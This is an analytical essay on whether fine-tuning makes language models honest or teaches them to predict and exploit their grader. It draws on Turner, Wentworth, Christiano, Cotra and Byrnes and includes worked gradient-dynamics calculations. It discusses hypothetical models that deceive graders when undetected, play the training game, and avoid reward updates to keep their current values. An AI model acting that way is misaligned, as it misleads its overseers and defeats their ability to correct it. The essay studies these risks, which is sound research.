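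A simple statistical model correctly predicted whether the agent would go for the cheese 82.4% of the time, using three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the paths divided. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close by.

Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in the network, each a grid of activations, that tracked where the cheese was. They replaced these activations with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. This changed the agent's most likely move at the dividing point in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Changing a single activation was often enough to send the agent towards a location the researchers chose.

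This is good evidence that a trained network can pursue the intended goal in addition to a proxy. It also gives Soares some support, because the network followed the proxy in many mazes even though it could track the cheese. The experiment can't show what a much more capable agent would do with such a mixture of goals once it began to reflect on them.

### The analogy with evolution

Langosco and colleagues use an analogy with evolution to show how a demanding goal comes with many proxies that are easier to pursue. For example, people care more about things like food and love than about how many descendants they have.

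Soares's essay *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* distinguishes two claims that people often conflate. The first, which he hopes is uncontroversial, is that humans regularly give up some genetic fitness for other things they value. The second is that if an AI valued goodness only in the way humans value fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Soares accepts that this stronger claim is more open to dispute. It responds to the objection that humans do value fitness, in addition to other things. Many people want children as well as careers, comfort and contraception, but this falls far short of maximising their number of descendants.

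The dog-breeding essay's objection, that the genome held no concept of fitness, is still the main weakness of the analogy. One possible reply is that early humans understood what grandchildren are. Counting surviving grandchildren would have been a much better guide to fitness than hunger or lust, yet hardly anyone plans their life around having as many as possible. So having a concept in the mind isn't enough to make it a goal.

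But each person learns what a grandchild is after birth. Mutations affect how the brain develops, and there may be no simple way for a mutation to strengthen a link to a concept that the brain will only acquire years later. Gradient descent can strengthen such a link directly. The grandchildren example shows that a mind can have a useful concept without making it a central goal, but it is weak evidence about how often this will happen when training can adjust the link directly.

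### Networks with no concept to use

Most of the experiments share this weakness. The CoinRun agent began with random weights and saw coins only beside the final wall. It had never needed to tell a coin from the end of a level, so it may have had no separate concept of a coin for the rewards to strengthen. Turner's story assumes the concept exists before reward training begins, so he could accept the CoinRun result and still defend his story.

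The same is true of Shah and colleagues' networks. The simple feature was almost ready to use in the input, but the networks had to build the complex ones from scratch. Shah and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, the weights on the simple feature grow during training while those on a more complex one barely change. The weights in that proof start at small random values, which are very different from the values a pretrained model starts with.

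Pretraining could also change which features count as simple. Detecting dishonesty from raw text would take an extremely complicated rule, but a single dividing line might be enough in a model's activations, since simple probes like those of Boxo and colleagues can detect deception well in larger models. A probe could presumably find hedging just as easily. In Marty and colleagues' terms, a rule that points to an existing concept may take far fewer bits than a rule that defines it. The preference for simple features would then no longer clearly favour the proxy, and might even favour the concept.

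Some early evidence comes from pretrained language models. Geirhos and colleagues cite work in which BERT picked out the correct line of an argument more often than chance by looking for words such as "not", and they conclude that the pretraining of BERT and GPT-2 had not solved the problem. But those models, from 2018 and 2019, were very weak by current standards and may not have had a usable concept of a sound argument.

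To show that the proxy view applies to current language models, researchers would first have to establish that a model had the concept before fine-tuning. They would then fine-tune it on examples where the concept and a proxy always agreed, with rewards that fit both equally well, and test it on cases where the two disagreed. If the model followed the proxy in those cases, already having the concept was not enough to make fine-tuning reinforce it over the proxy. Training the same network from random weights on the same examples would show how much difference pretraining had made.

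Testing one proxy would not support a general conclusion, because a model might rely on an odd word at the start of every honest answer but ignore a subtler feature, such as slightly longer sentences. To support Soares's claim that training strengthens proxies rather than the concept, researchers would need to remove the concept from the model's activations, including any redundant copies, and find that its answers stayed the same. If the answers changed, the model would be using the concept as well as the proxy, as Turner expects.

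## The view that training ends by strengthening a model of the grader

The concept of honesty and a prediction of the grader's verdict fit the training data equally well only as long as the grader is right. The grader view is about what happens when the grader makes mistakes.

John Wentworth had expected his own early proposal to fail for this reason, and he raised the problem again in a comment on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*. Turner's story assumed that a "diamond" feature would perfectly separate the rewarded cases from the penalised ones. Wentworth called this a fatal flaw, because people mislabel some examples, especially in a large and varied dataset. Once a model represents the labelling process, that representation also predicts the labels that the diamond concept gets wrong. The concept does better on other examples only through random noise, so training strengthens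 the representation of the labelling process more.

### A thousand labels, thirty of them wrong

Suppose a grader labels 1,000 answers as honest or dishonest and gets 970 right. The other 30 are false answers that cite a source the grader can't open, and it labels them all honest. Correctly judging each answer's honesty would match 970 of the grader's labels, while accurately predicting the grader would match all 1,000.

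How much this matters depends on how training turns matches into influence. Suppose each feature gains a point for every label it matches and loses one for every label it misses. The concept ends with 940 points and the prediction with 1,000. If the two conflict on new questions of the same kind, and each determines the answer in proportion to its points, the model will still tell the truth on about 48% of them.

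Suppose that every match doubles a feature's influence relative to a feature that misses. The 970 correct labels leave the balance unchanged, because both features match them. The 30 wrong labels give the feature that predicts the grader's label an advantage of 2³⁰, or about a billion to one, so the model will almost never tell the truth when it conflicts with that prediction.

Wentworth expected something like the second case, with a feature's influence growing exponentially as it predicts more of the labels. Turner replied that his story didn't need perfect labels. He expected the strength of the motive to vary fairly smoothly with the quality of the labelling, except that very poor labelling might leave the motive too weak to affect the agent's plans. He thought a trainer's occasional mistakes would slightly strengthen some irrelevant habit, such as turning around near walls, but the agent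 would still care a lot about diamonds.

A slip of the hand is a random error, but Wentworth was worried about systematic ones. Turner's better defence is the smooth relationship, which he called a hypothesis. Wentworth later said that exponential growth wasn't obvious either, but that his argument didn't depend on it. The argument could instead rest on long training on varied data, or on a competition between motives in which the best-fitting one takes over completely.

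Perfect labels would remove this pressure, but *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) points out that telling the truth would only go back to scoring as well as telling questioners what they already believe.

### How much of the grader the model needs to represent

Quintin Pope, who has worked with Turner on how training forms values, doubted that a model would discover the labelling process. People don't learn that their brains have reward circuits by enjoying things. They have to read neuroscience, and even neuroscientists don't usually make activating those circuits their goal. Pope also argued that gradient descent readily leads networks to memorise exceptions to a simple rule without finding the more complex rule behind them, as Shah and colleagues' networks apparently did. In the example, a model could keep using its concept of honesty and memorise the 30 exceptions.

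Wentworth partly accepted this and offered a weaker version of his argument. Human mistakes usually follow simple patterns, so a model can exploit them without representing the whole process. In the example, the rule "honest, or cites a source that won't open" matches all 1,000 labels without referring to a grader.

That rule is a proxy, although training now favours it because it fits better than the concept, not because it is simpler. It would do less damage than a full model of the grader, because a model that had learned only this rule would not tend to exploit a grader who was bad at arithmetic.

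Turner also objected that the agent in his scenario begins reward training with a concept of diamonds but has never seen the trainers at work. He asked why gradient descent would build a representation of their labelling when it could use the concept already there. Wentworth answered that the agent doesn't start with the whole motive either. It has to assemble "approach diamonds" from simpler concepts, much as a speaker assembles a sentence from words, so the length of that sentence should be compared with the length of the one for a motive based on the trainers' labelling.

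For honesty, the two sentences might be "my answer matches my own estimate" and "the grader will believe my answer", and neither seems much shorter than the other. Turner's point about timing is also weaker for a language model, because it has been trained on a lot of text about how people judge answers before anyone starts judging its own.

### Two ways to answer a question

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes the same choice in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021). He imagines developers who train an AI to do some task, such as making money, and also to answer questions about the world, using only questions that people can answer reliably. If the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, they want it to tell them about the merger. If it inferred the merger from talks between executives, they want to hear about the talks too.

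Under what Christiano calls the "intended policy", an AI answers questions by translating its own model of the world into language. Under the "instrumental policy", it predicts what a person would answer or, more generally, says whatever scores well. The two policies agree on the training questions but can differ on questions that no person could answer unaided. For example, the AI might work out that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow. If asked, it would say so under the intended policy, but under the instrumental policy it would give the answer it expected from a person who had missed the signs.

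Besides the argument from wrong labels, Christiano gives a second reason why training might produce the instrumental policy, which applies even when every label is right. An AI that already predicts people can reuse that machinery to answer questions, whereas it may need new machinery to put its own thoughts into words. In his example, a model of the world takes a trillion bits to describe. Translating it into language takes another 10,000 bits, but predicting human answers takes only 1,000, because the people in the model already know how to use language. A learner biased toward short descriptions would therefore learn to predict human answers.

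These figures are invented, and the real ones may be very different for a language model, which has learned both to use language and to predict what people write. But Christiano also argues that if developers keep collecting data and making mistakes that they neither correct nor ignore, training will eventually arrive at the instrumental policy, however strongly the system favoured honesty at first.

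The compression measure from Marty and colleagues gives an idea of how long this might take. Suppose the honesty rule takes 9,000 fewer bits to describe than a model of the grader, and the grader makes systematic mistakes on 3% of answers. Correcting the honesty rule's predictions then takes about 0.19 bits per label, so an ideal compressor would switch to predicting the grader after about 46,000 labels. If the grader made mistakes on only 0.1% of answers, the switch would take about 790,000 labels. Cleaner labels greatly delay the switch but don't prevent it, at least for a learner that works like an ideal compressor.

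Even training on correct answers can push a model towards imitating people. A commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out that there are many ways to word a correct answer, and a model that has to match a person's wording needs to understand how that person thinks. Christiano proposed that developers stop training the model to imitate people and instead penalise an answer only if it was clearly worse than another, so that an honest answer would not be penalised for unusual wording.

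He also proposed using a slower, more careful labelling process to catch the mistakes of the ordinary one. A model that predicted the ordinary labels would then no longer fit all the data. A model could still learn to predict the careful process, so he relied on this being harder to represent. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), a follow-up its author worked on with Christiano, identified many problems with his proposal and ways to fix some of them.

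### A model that aims at the score

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra imagines a company that uses human feedback to train a powerful model, Alex, on many difficult tasks at once. Alex understands that it is a machine-learning model in training and knows a lot about the people judging it. Cotra expects Alex to "play the training game", behaving in whatever way scores well. This would often mean being honest, but Alex would deceive its judges when it could get a higher score that way without being detected.

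In her *Appendices*, Cotra considers whether better judges would solve the problem. In one scheme, 6th graders judge how honestly Alex talks to 3rd graders, 9th graders judge how it talks to 6th graders, and so on. Alex might learn that someone better informed is always judging it, so honest answers always score best. But a capable model would realise that the designers must eventually run out of better-informed people. It could act as if the best available judges were always watching and still exploit their mistakes. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s with its brightest scholars as judges, the most honest answers would not always have scored best.

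She has similar doubts about using a wide range of judges in the hope that their biases cancel out. Alex would be less sure who was judging it, which might often make it more honest. But it could still look for clues about the judge's politics and knowledge, or use tactics that work on nearly everyone, such as flattery. Developers could also set traps, such as an apparent chance to hack the website where judges enter their scores, and penalise Alex for taking it. This would probably discourage some bad behaviour, even in some cases where Alex could have got away with it. But Cotra thinks measures like these would only change how Alex tries to score well.

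This assumes that Alex has acquired that aim. Part of her explanation is that varied training makes the aim more useful. If the tasks are all similar, a model can do well with a few fixed habits, and developers might be able to make honesty one of them. If the tasks keep changing, a model will probably do better by working out how to get the most reward in each new situation. This is a good reason to think such a model would score well, but gradient descent might not find it.

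Cotra challenges sceptics to show that they can predict such failures. They would first have to demonstrate that a pretrained model has some capability, such as recognising red, and then choose a reward that should favour using it, such as one for approaching red objects. They would then have to predict a particular departure, for instance that the model will approach purple objects because that is more natural for gradient descent, and show that the prediction was right. Cotra says that many such results, across different domains, would probably change her views a lot.

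The CoinRun experiment doesn't meet this challenge. Running to the end of the level earned the reward throughout training, so gradient descent did not favor it over a policy that would have scored better. A suitable test for honesty would start with a model that can identify which lies its grader will miss. Researchers would then reward it according to that grader's verdicts and predict that it would tell the truth anyway.

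Cotra didn't think such experiments on 2022 models would reveal much, because she believed those models lacked the creativity and awareness to play the training game. She compared the experiments to aliens studying mice to learn whether humans will conquer their planet. The challenge is also rather demanding, since someone could reasonably expect gradient descent to miss the highest-scoring policy without knowing which policy it will find instead.

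### Whether an early concept keeps its place

Suppose the concept view is right about the start of training, and the model soon gets nearly all the available reward by acting on its concept of honesty. Would further training then replace that concept?

Turner thinks there would be little pressure to replace a learned concept with a model of the grader. Once a concept guides the decisions that earn reward, each reward strengthens it, leaving little gradient to build a replacement. The agent may also act to protect the concept. In one of his examples, an agent that has earned a reward of 1 for each raspberry enters a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If it understands its training, it can foresee that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries in future and so get fewer raspberries. It therefore avoids the blueberry, which prevents the update.

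A commenter objected that an agent that can predict this update can also predict the larger reward, and would go for the blueberry. Another replied that the agent acts on what it has learned to value, which may not be the reward. So the example works only if the agent understands its training well and already has a stable preference for something else.

In a discussion of another essay by Turner, Christiano disputed its claim that trained agents won't necessarily aim at reward. If a system understands the world well, he wrote, choosing whatever it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so gradient descent will usually select the reward-seeking policy over time. He accepted that gradient descent doesn't always find the best policy, but he wanted a specific reason to think it would miss this one. He compared the situation to that of GPT-3, an early large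 language model, which presumably began with statistical associations between words but still learned to use their meanings.

Turner answered that gradient descent changes the computations that led to a decision. An agent that learns to move right when the exit is on the right must distinguish exits from walls, so training will develop features for both. The agent does not need to represent where the computer stores its reward. Turner also said that the language-model comparison was imperfect, because in ordinary prediction training the correct next word gives an exact direction for improvement, while in reward training the model learns only from answers it has tried.

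This is probably the most important point in the dispute, because Turner accepted that an agent forced to experience tampering with its own reward would come to seek it. His defence depends mainly on the agent not having such experiences. To estimate how much protection this might offer, suppose the training set includes 30 questions on which a particular lie scores higher than the truth, and the model gives eight answers to each. If all eight answers to a question are truthful and earn the same reward, they don't change the model.

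If the model tells such a lie in 1% of its answers, about 8% of these groups will include one, so one pass through the 30 questions will produce about two updates in favour of lying. Each update makes the next more likely. If the model lies only once in 10,000 answers, developers would need about 40 passes to expect even one such update. An early habit of honesty could therefore last a long time in reward training. It would offer no such protection if developers trained the model directly on a fixed set of labelled answers that included the lies.

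The order in which the model learns things could also matter. A commenter on the diamond story described two possible sequences. In the first, the agent comes to value diamonds, learns how the trainers make mistakes, exploits those mistakes, and gradually comes to value whatever gets a good label. In the second, it decides to keep valuing diamonds before it learns about the mistakes, and then avoids exploiting them so that its values don't change. Wentworth agreed that the second sequence was possible but thought that controlling one's own training was a very advanced skill that would come much later than noticing the labelling process. The commenter replied that it might be extremely easy in this case, since the agent would mostly just have to keep doing what it was already doing.

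The forum writer David W. argues that a flawed early goal should improve. Suppose developers train a model to follow directions within ethical norms that it only partly understands. When its misunderstanding lowers its reward, gradient descent could either refine the existing goal or create a separate, more accurate concept and redirect the model's behaviour to that. Refining the goal takes a much smaller change and improves performance immediately, whereas the first small step towards a separate concept would bring no benefit on its own.

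The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how well the model would have to understand the goal for this to work. If its goal is effectively "ethical norms, whatever those turn out to be", the goal can become more accurate as the model learns. But if the goal forms while the model has only a rough idea of ethical norms, that rough idea is a proxy, and the model may keep it even after learning what the developers meant. David W. replied that the model only needs to aim at its best estimate of the goal, and that it has no reason to protect an earlier estimate because it can't tell its best estimate apart from the goal.

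David W. was arguing against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to protect some unrelated goal. His argument is much less reassuring about mistaken graders. If gradient descent keeps refining the model's goal to fit the rewards, it will fit the 30 wrong labels as well as the 970 right ones. Kokotajlo similarly noted that real human feedback will sometimes reward lying, in ways that a model can predict. A small change to an existing goal could therefore turn "be honest" into "be honest unless the grader prefers otherwise".

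### Stopping early or continuing

If continued training can spoil a good motive, developers might try stopping before that happens. Steven Byrnes examines this idea in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He considers a future brain-like AI with one learning process for facts and another for desires, so developers could stop changing its desires while it continued to learn about the world. Current language models don't have this clean division.

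Continuing to update the desires, which Byrnes calls sculpting, brings them closer to the reward as the developers wrote it, including any mistakes. If human approval is part of the reward, a sufficiently capable AI might force people to approve, for instance by kidnapping their families. Stopping the updates preserves whatever desires the AI has at that point, which may depend on the order of its experiences or even on the random seed.

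They may also rest on concepts that stop making sense in new situations. Suppose an AI has learned to value helpfulness and could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. Doing so would fit some parts of the concept of helpfulness very well and others badly. A person would think it over and consult their moral feelings, but the AI may have nothing comparable. Byrnes considers this the major danger of stopping too soon.

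Byrnes doesn't think a fixed stopping time would work. Stopping early helps with ordinary overfitting because a network tends to learn the real pattern before the noise. Wentworth's early proposal similarly relied on the AI learning the simple concept of human values before a detailed model of how people collected the data. Byrnes doubts that the desired concept is always the simpler one. For example, "don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require a model of what the other person believes. He is fairly sure that an AI would learn "don't get caught being misleading" first, because it is directly connected to the person's annoyance when they catch a lie.

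If he is right, the trouble could begin with the first update, and developers would have no good moment to stop. But he gives no experimental evidence for this, and the order could differ in a language model that learned about both honesty and getting caught during pretraining. He prefers selective limits, which block some changes to the AI's desires and allow others, but he doesn't offer a finished plan. His examples include human compassion, which he thinks people learn mainly when others are physically present and don't unlearn when those others are absent.

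### Predictions for honesty

In the running example, the grader view predicts the blunt correction in case A and the false report in case B. It also predicts that a model will be dishonest mostly where the grader is wrong or can't check. More training on the same flawed rewards should increase dishonesty there, even as the model scores better overall. The change should come sooner if the grader makes more systematic mistakes or the model often tries answers that exploit them.

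The view makes a weaker prediction about early training. A concept or a surface proxy might control the answers for a long time, especially if the grader rarely makes mistakes. If the grader never makes predictable mistakes, the argument from wrong labels gives no reason to expect training to end with a model of the grader. The view would then need something like Christiano's claim that predicting people is simpler than reporting one's own view.

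Researchers could change the grader's weaknesses to test whether an AI has learned a full model of the grader or only a few exceptions. Suppose the AI has learned to cite sources that won't open. Researchers could tell it that a new grader checks every source but never checks arithmetic. If the AI then corrects its sources and makes false claims about sums, it is probably using a general prediction of what the grader will approve. If it keeps citing sources that won't open, it has probably learned only the old grader's particular mistakes.

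## How a gradient update chooses between features that fit equally well

Turner, Soares and Wentworth all predict which of a network's connections gradient descent will strengthen. A short formula gives the size of each change, and with only two features we can solve the whole course of training exactly.

### How a step on one answer changes another

Let f(x) be the model's output on an example x, such as a score for how strongly the model favours an answer in the running example. Training sets a target y and measures the error as half the squared difference between y and f(x). The gradient of the output has one number for each weight, the rate at which f(x) changes as that weight increases.

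A training step on x changes each weight by the step size η, times the remaining gap y − f(x), times that weight's number in the list. Other answers depend on the same weights, so their scores move too. To find the effect on another answer, x′, multiply each weight's change by its number in the list for x′ and add up the results:

change in f(x′) ≈ η × K(x′, x) × (y − f(x))

K(x′, x) measures the similarity of the two gradients by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. It is large if the same weight changes raise both outputs, near zero if the outputs depend on different weights, and negative if the weight changes that raise one output lower the other. The formula is approximate because it omits terms that shrink with the square of the step size.

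The step size scales every change equally, so it doesn't affect which feature is reinforced. The gap y − f(x) determines how strongly an example still affects the model. Once the gap reaches zero, the example stops changing any outputs, including those on other examples. The similarity between examples therefore determines which other outputs a step changes. Suppose a trainer rewards "Perhaps around 1640, though accounts differ." If this answer's score depends mostly on weights attached to hedging, the step will also raise the score of the hedged falsehood in case B. If it depends mostly on weights attached to the model's own estimate, the step will raise the score of the blunt correction in case A.

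A language model has an output for every word in its vocabulary, so it needs a longer version of the formula. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) gives the change in the log-probabilities of the next word as −η × A × K × G. G is the error, which is the model's current probabilities minus the target. If the model gives "Perhaps" a probability of 20% and the training text has "Perhaps" next, G is −0.8 for that word and slightly positive for the others. K holds a gradient similarity for each pair of words, and A keeps the probabilities adding up to one. A whole answer combines the effects of all its words, so *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which is about models that refuse harmless requests, simplifies the calculation by following only the first word of the reply.

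Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, demonstrates the effect on handwritten digits. One gradient step on a picture of a 4 also made the network more likely to label a 9 as a 4, because the two pictures have similar gradients, but it barely changed how the network labeled a 0. After an erratic start, the ranking of these similarities stayed fairly stable for most of training.

That stability is not guaranteed. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, predict that one example's influence on another can peak sharply or change sign as a network moves between stages of learning, and they confirmed this in a toy model. The formula still holds at each step, but a similarity measured at the start of fine-tuning may be a poor guide to the similarity at the end.

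### The same formula with rewards

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) extends the formula to reward training. The reward sets the size and direction of each sampled answer's push on its own words. The change in any other answer is the sum of these pushes, each multiplied by a gradient similarity as before.

Tomihari splits the similarity into two parts. The representation part compares the activations entering the model's last layer, which turns them into word probabilities. The gradient part compares how the earlier layers affect the output. In two small language models, the activations for different texts pointed in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Tomihari proves that if these similarities are never negative, then in every context the representation part of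 a rewarded step raises the sampled word more than any other word.

A gradient update could reinforce a surface proxy directly. Rewarding "Perhaps" in an answer about an uncertain date would make "Perhaps" more likely in answers about capitals too, even when the model is sure of the answer. But penalising answers that contain the word makes it less likely, so a word equally common in rewarded and penalised answers gains little. Part of the gradient can also depend on context, so it could tie the hedge to an internal signal of uncertainty. Tomihari argues that effective learning needs this context-dependent part, but the experiments measured the model's confidence and the speed of training, not honesty.

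Penalising rejected answers can also make the preferred ones less likely. Ren and Sutherland describe this "squeezing effect" in direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It occurs when training runs too long on answers that the model didn't produce itself. The error term suggests why. Penalising a word reverses the sign of G, which lowers that word's score and raises the others in proportion to their existing probabilities, so most of the gain goes to whichever of them was already most likely. Penalising a lie therefore helps the model tell the truth only if it was already fairly likely to do so.

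### Two features that always agree

The simplest model that allows a choice between features has two of them. Let c represent the concept, honesty, with value +1 for an honest answer and −1 for a dishonest one. Let p represent the proxy, with value +1 if the answer hedges or cites a source and −1 if it doesn't. Each feature takes its two values equally often. The network represents the features with amplitudes a_c and a_p, and it learns one weight for each. Amplitude is a simple measure of availability. A feature with amplitude 3 can move the output by 1 with a weight of 1/3, while a feature with amplitude 1 needs a weight of 1.

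Multiplying a feature's weight by its amplitude gives its influence, b_c or b_p, and the output is b_c·c + b_p·p. Both influences start at zero, and the label is always c. The correlation between the features is r, so they always agree if r = 1, and agree on 95% of answers if r = 0.9. With squared error and very small steps, the influences change at these rates:

db_c/dt = a_c²(1 − b_c − r·b_p)

db_p/dt = a_p²(r − b_p − r·b_c)

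Each bracket measures how much of the remaining error the feature could explain. The amplitude counts twice because a stronger feature has a larger gradient, so its weight moves further, and each unit of that weight changes the output more.

Suppose the proxy is three times as strong as the concept, so a_c = 1 and a_p = 3, and the two always agree in the training data. The brackets are then identical, and the proxy's influence grows nine times as fast throughout. Training ends when the influences add up to 1, with b_c = 0.1 and b_p = 0.9. Every training answer then has the right score, but an honest answer without a hedge scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the model follows the proxy rather than the concept. If the amplitudes are swapped, the same answer scores +0.8, even though the training data are the same.

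The first formula gives this result after a single step. A hedged honest answer has a gradient similarity of 1 + 9 = 10 with itself and 1 − 9 = −8 with a blunt honest answer. Each step that raises the hedged answer's score by 0.1 therefore lowers the blunt answer's score by 0.08.

Gradient descent from zero ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Here the weights are 0.1 for the concept and 0.3 for the proxy, which gives a sum of 0.1. Using the concept alone would give a sum of 1, and the proxy alone about 0.11. The concept therefore gets some influence, as Turner would expect, but too little to determine the output when the two features conflict. In Turner's diamond story and the calculation based on it, by contrast, "diamond", "gem" and "shiny" all had the same amplitude.

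### When the proxy is sometimes wrong

If the proxy is wrong on 5% of the training answers, so that r = 0.9, and the other numbers stay the same, the proxy's influence at first grows about 8 times as fast as the concept's. After that, the answers on which the proxy is wrong begin to matter.

| Training time | Concept's influence | Proxy's influence | Score for a blunt honest answer | Squared error left |
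|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.77 | −0.62 | 14% |
| 3.2 | 0.48 | 0.48 | about 0 | 5% |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.2% |
| End | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Training moves quickly in one direction and slowly in another. In the fast direction, at a rate of about 9.8, both influences grow, but most of the growth goes to the proxy. In the slow direction, at a rate of about 0.17, the concept replaces the proxy. By time 0.4, training has removed 86% of the error, but the model still firmly rejects blunt honest answers. It takes about eight times as long to reach a neutral output on them.

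A developer who stopped training when the error curve flattened would get a model that relied mostly on the proxy. The model would be right on 95% of ordinary test answers, which might look good enough.

With enough training, the concept takes over completely, because the proxy gets the exceptions wrong. The amplitudes affect only how long this takes. This is encouraging for the concept view, but the model starts with the concept ready to use and has no other way to fit the exceptions. Shah and colleagues' networks also had a proxy that was wrong 5% of the time, but they never switched to the better features, which they would have had to learn from scratch.

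### When the label is the grader's verdict

The same equations describe the grader view if the label is the grader's verdict, g. If the model has a feature that predicts g perfectly, including the grader's mistakes, then the concept of honesty is the imperfect proxy. In the earlier example, the grader labelled 970 of 1,000 answers correctly, so the correlation between honesty and g is 0.94 if honest and dishonest answers are equally common and the grader gives each verdict equally often.

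In this example, the concept instead has the larger amplitude, 3 against 1 for the grader feature. The concept's influence at first grows about 8.5 times as fast and reaches 0.81 by time 0.5. A model at that stage would be honest even where the grader would reward a lie. But the grader feature overtakes the concept at about time 5.4 and eventually has all the influence. If the grader is wrong on only 0.1% of answers, the grader feature overtakes the concept at about time 163, thirty times as late.

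In this model, as Wentworth argued, even rare systematic errors eventually give control to the grader feature. Turner expected the strength of the motive to vary smoothly with label quality, but here label quality affects only how long the concept keeps its influence, not how much it has in the end. Real fine-tuning may stop well before that point, so the delay could matter more than the final outcome.

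The result also depends on the model having a ready feature for the grader's mistakes, which Pope doubted. Ren describes what can happen when wrong labels are isolated. A small network learned to sort synthetic examples into three classes, but some examples close to the centre of one class had another class's label. The network's prediction for such an example first moved towards the correct class, then turned towards the wrong label. Early on, training on similar examples with correct labels moved the prediction towards the correct class. As the network learned those examples, their errors shrank and they stopped having this effect, so the example's own label determined where its prediction went. The network can learn a wrong label this way without any general model of how the mistakes arose.

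### How one feature can starve another

Squared error makes the equations easy to solve, but classifiers usually train with logistic loss, and language models train with cross-entropy, which extends logistic loss to a choice among many words. Let m be the output times the correct label, so m is large when the model is confidently right. Under logistic loss, each example's gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.5 when m = 0 and about 0.007 when m = 5. If hedging alone brings an answer from m = 0 to m = 5, that answer's gradient on the honesty weight shrinks to about 1/75 of its original size.

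*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a related effect, in which frequent features leave too little gradient for rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues formally define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the network's response to the second at the end of training. They prove that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength in a simplified network trained with cross-entropy.

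A small change in the data can make a network ignore a feature it would otherwise use. In one experiment, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two groups of points on a plane. When the horizontal position wasn't quite enough to separate them, the network also used the vertical position and learned a curved boundary. When the points were shifted slightly so that the horizontal position was enough, the network ignored the vertical one. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation didn't change this.

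In the two-feature example with r = 1, logistic loss never completely stops increasing the two influences, and their ratio stays at nine to one. When the training answers reach m = 5, a blunt honest answer scores −4, so the model wrongly gives a 98% probability that the answer is dishonest, and further training raises that probability.

If the proxy makes mistakes, the examples it gets wrong keep producing large gradients, which in this simple model would eventually favour the concept. But if a large network memorises those examples, their gradients disappear too.

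The experiments on real images are harder to interpret. In one, networks sorted digits into 0–4 and 5–9, with colours that matched the label in 80–90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Ordinary training gave 23.7% accuracy on the test images. But a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the shape of the digit could match at most 75% of them. Colour was therefore the better predictor in training, and a network could prefer it even if learning colour did not suppress the learning of shape.

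A second test, on hair colour in photographs of celebrities, is stronger evidence. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training data. The network was right on 94.6% of photographs overall but only 40.4% of those showing blond men.

Pezeshki and colleagues tried to reduce starvation by penalising large outputs. The penalty keeps the network from becoming very confident from one feature alone, so the training examples continue to help it learn others. Accuracy rose to 68.4% on the coloured digits and 83.2% on the rarest group of photographs. The penalised network still learned to use colour. On blank images that had only a colour, it and the ordinary network both scored 9.4%, but the ordinary network was much more confident. Because the penalised network was less confident in colour, the shape of the digit could outweigh it. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the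 settings for the digits using the test environment and tuned four settings for the hair-colour task.

Pezeshki and colleagues compare the problem to learning chess from a book in which a red arrow marks every best move. Once a network learns to follow the arrows, training no longer pushes it to learn chess. In their view, using the arrows would be fine if the network also learned chess.

Gradient starvation can also protect a concept, because it favours whichever feature reduces the error first. Turner's argument that an early diamond concept leaves little gradient to build a replacement depends on this mechanism.

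### Availability against predictiveness

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied a feature's availability and its predictiveness separately. They gave each example a "core" value that predicted its class 90% of the time and a "shortcut" value that did so at most 90% of the time. To make each 100-number input, they multiplied each value by an amplification factor, placed it along a random direction, and added the two results. The amplification factor corresponds to amplitude in the worked example.

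Because the core feature and the shortcut were both noisy, even the best possible classifier would use the shortcut to some extent. Hermann and colleagues measured how much *more* a trained network relied on the shortcut than that classifier did, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the features were equally predictive, networks favored the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they favored the shortcut even when it was less predictive, with an excess reliance of 0.53 in one example. When the shortcut had 64 times the core feature's amplification and 85% predictiveness, deeper networks were more biased toward it than shallow ones.

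A similar effect appeared in pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape carried one of the features. A standard image network relied too heavily on whichever shape was larger. When the shortcut was four times as available as the other feature, the network remained biased towards it even though it was less predictive.

In photographs of birds, the type of bird predicted the label 99% of the time, but networks still used the background more than its predictiveness justified. They classified birds on misleading backgrounds more accurately when the researchers made the bird larger or removed patches or colour from the background. Networks pretrained on a large collection of photographs showed similar effects.

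Hermann and colleagues also derive a formula for the trade-off in a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and class separation, where separation is the distance from zero to the centre of each class. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a separation of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a separation of 1.04. By this formula, the network is more sensitive to the weaker predictor if that feature is amplified at least about 24% more than the stronger one.

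That threshold gives the direction of the difference between the features but not its size. Hermann and colleagues made several approximations, and the difference first appears in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, so it could be tiny just above the threshold.

They also prove that a linear network has no bias towards available features. This is compatible with the result of 0.1 and 0.9 above, because the proof concerns how rescaling a feature changes the agreement between two normalised predictions. In their approximation, a linear network has only one function to scale up or down, so the agreement never changes. That function still weights each feature by the square of its amplification, as in the worked example. In their experiments, the features also disagreed on some examples, which gave even a linear model evidence for correcting the balance.

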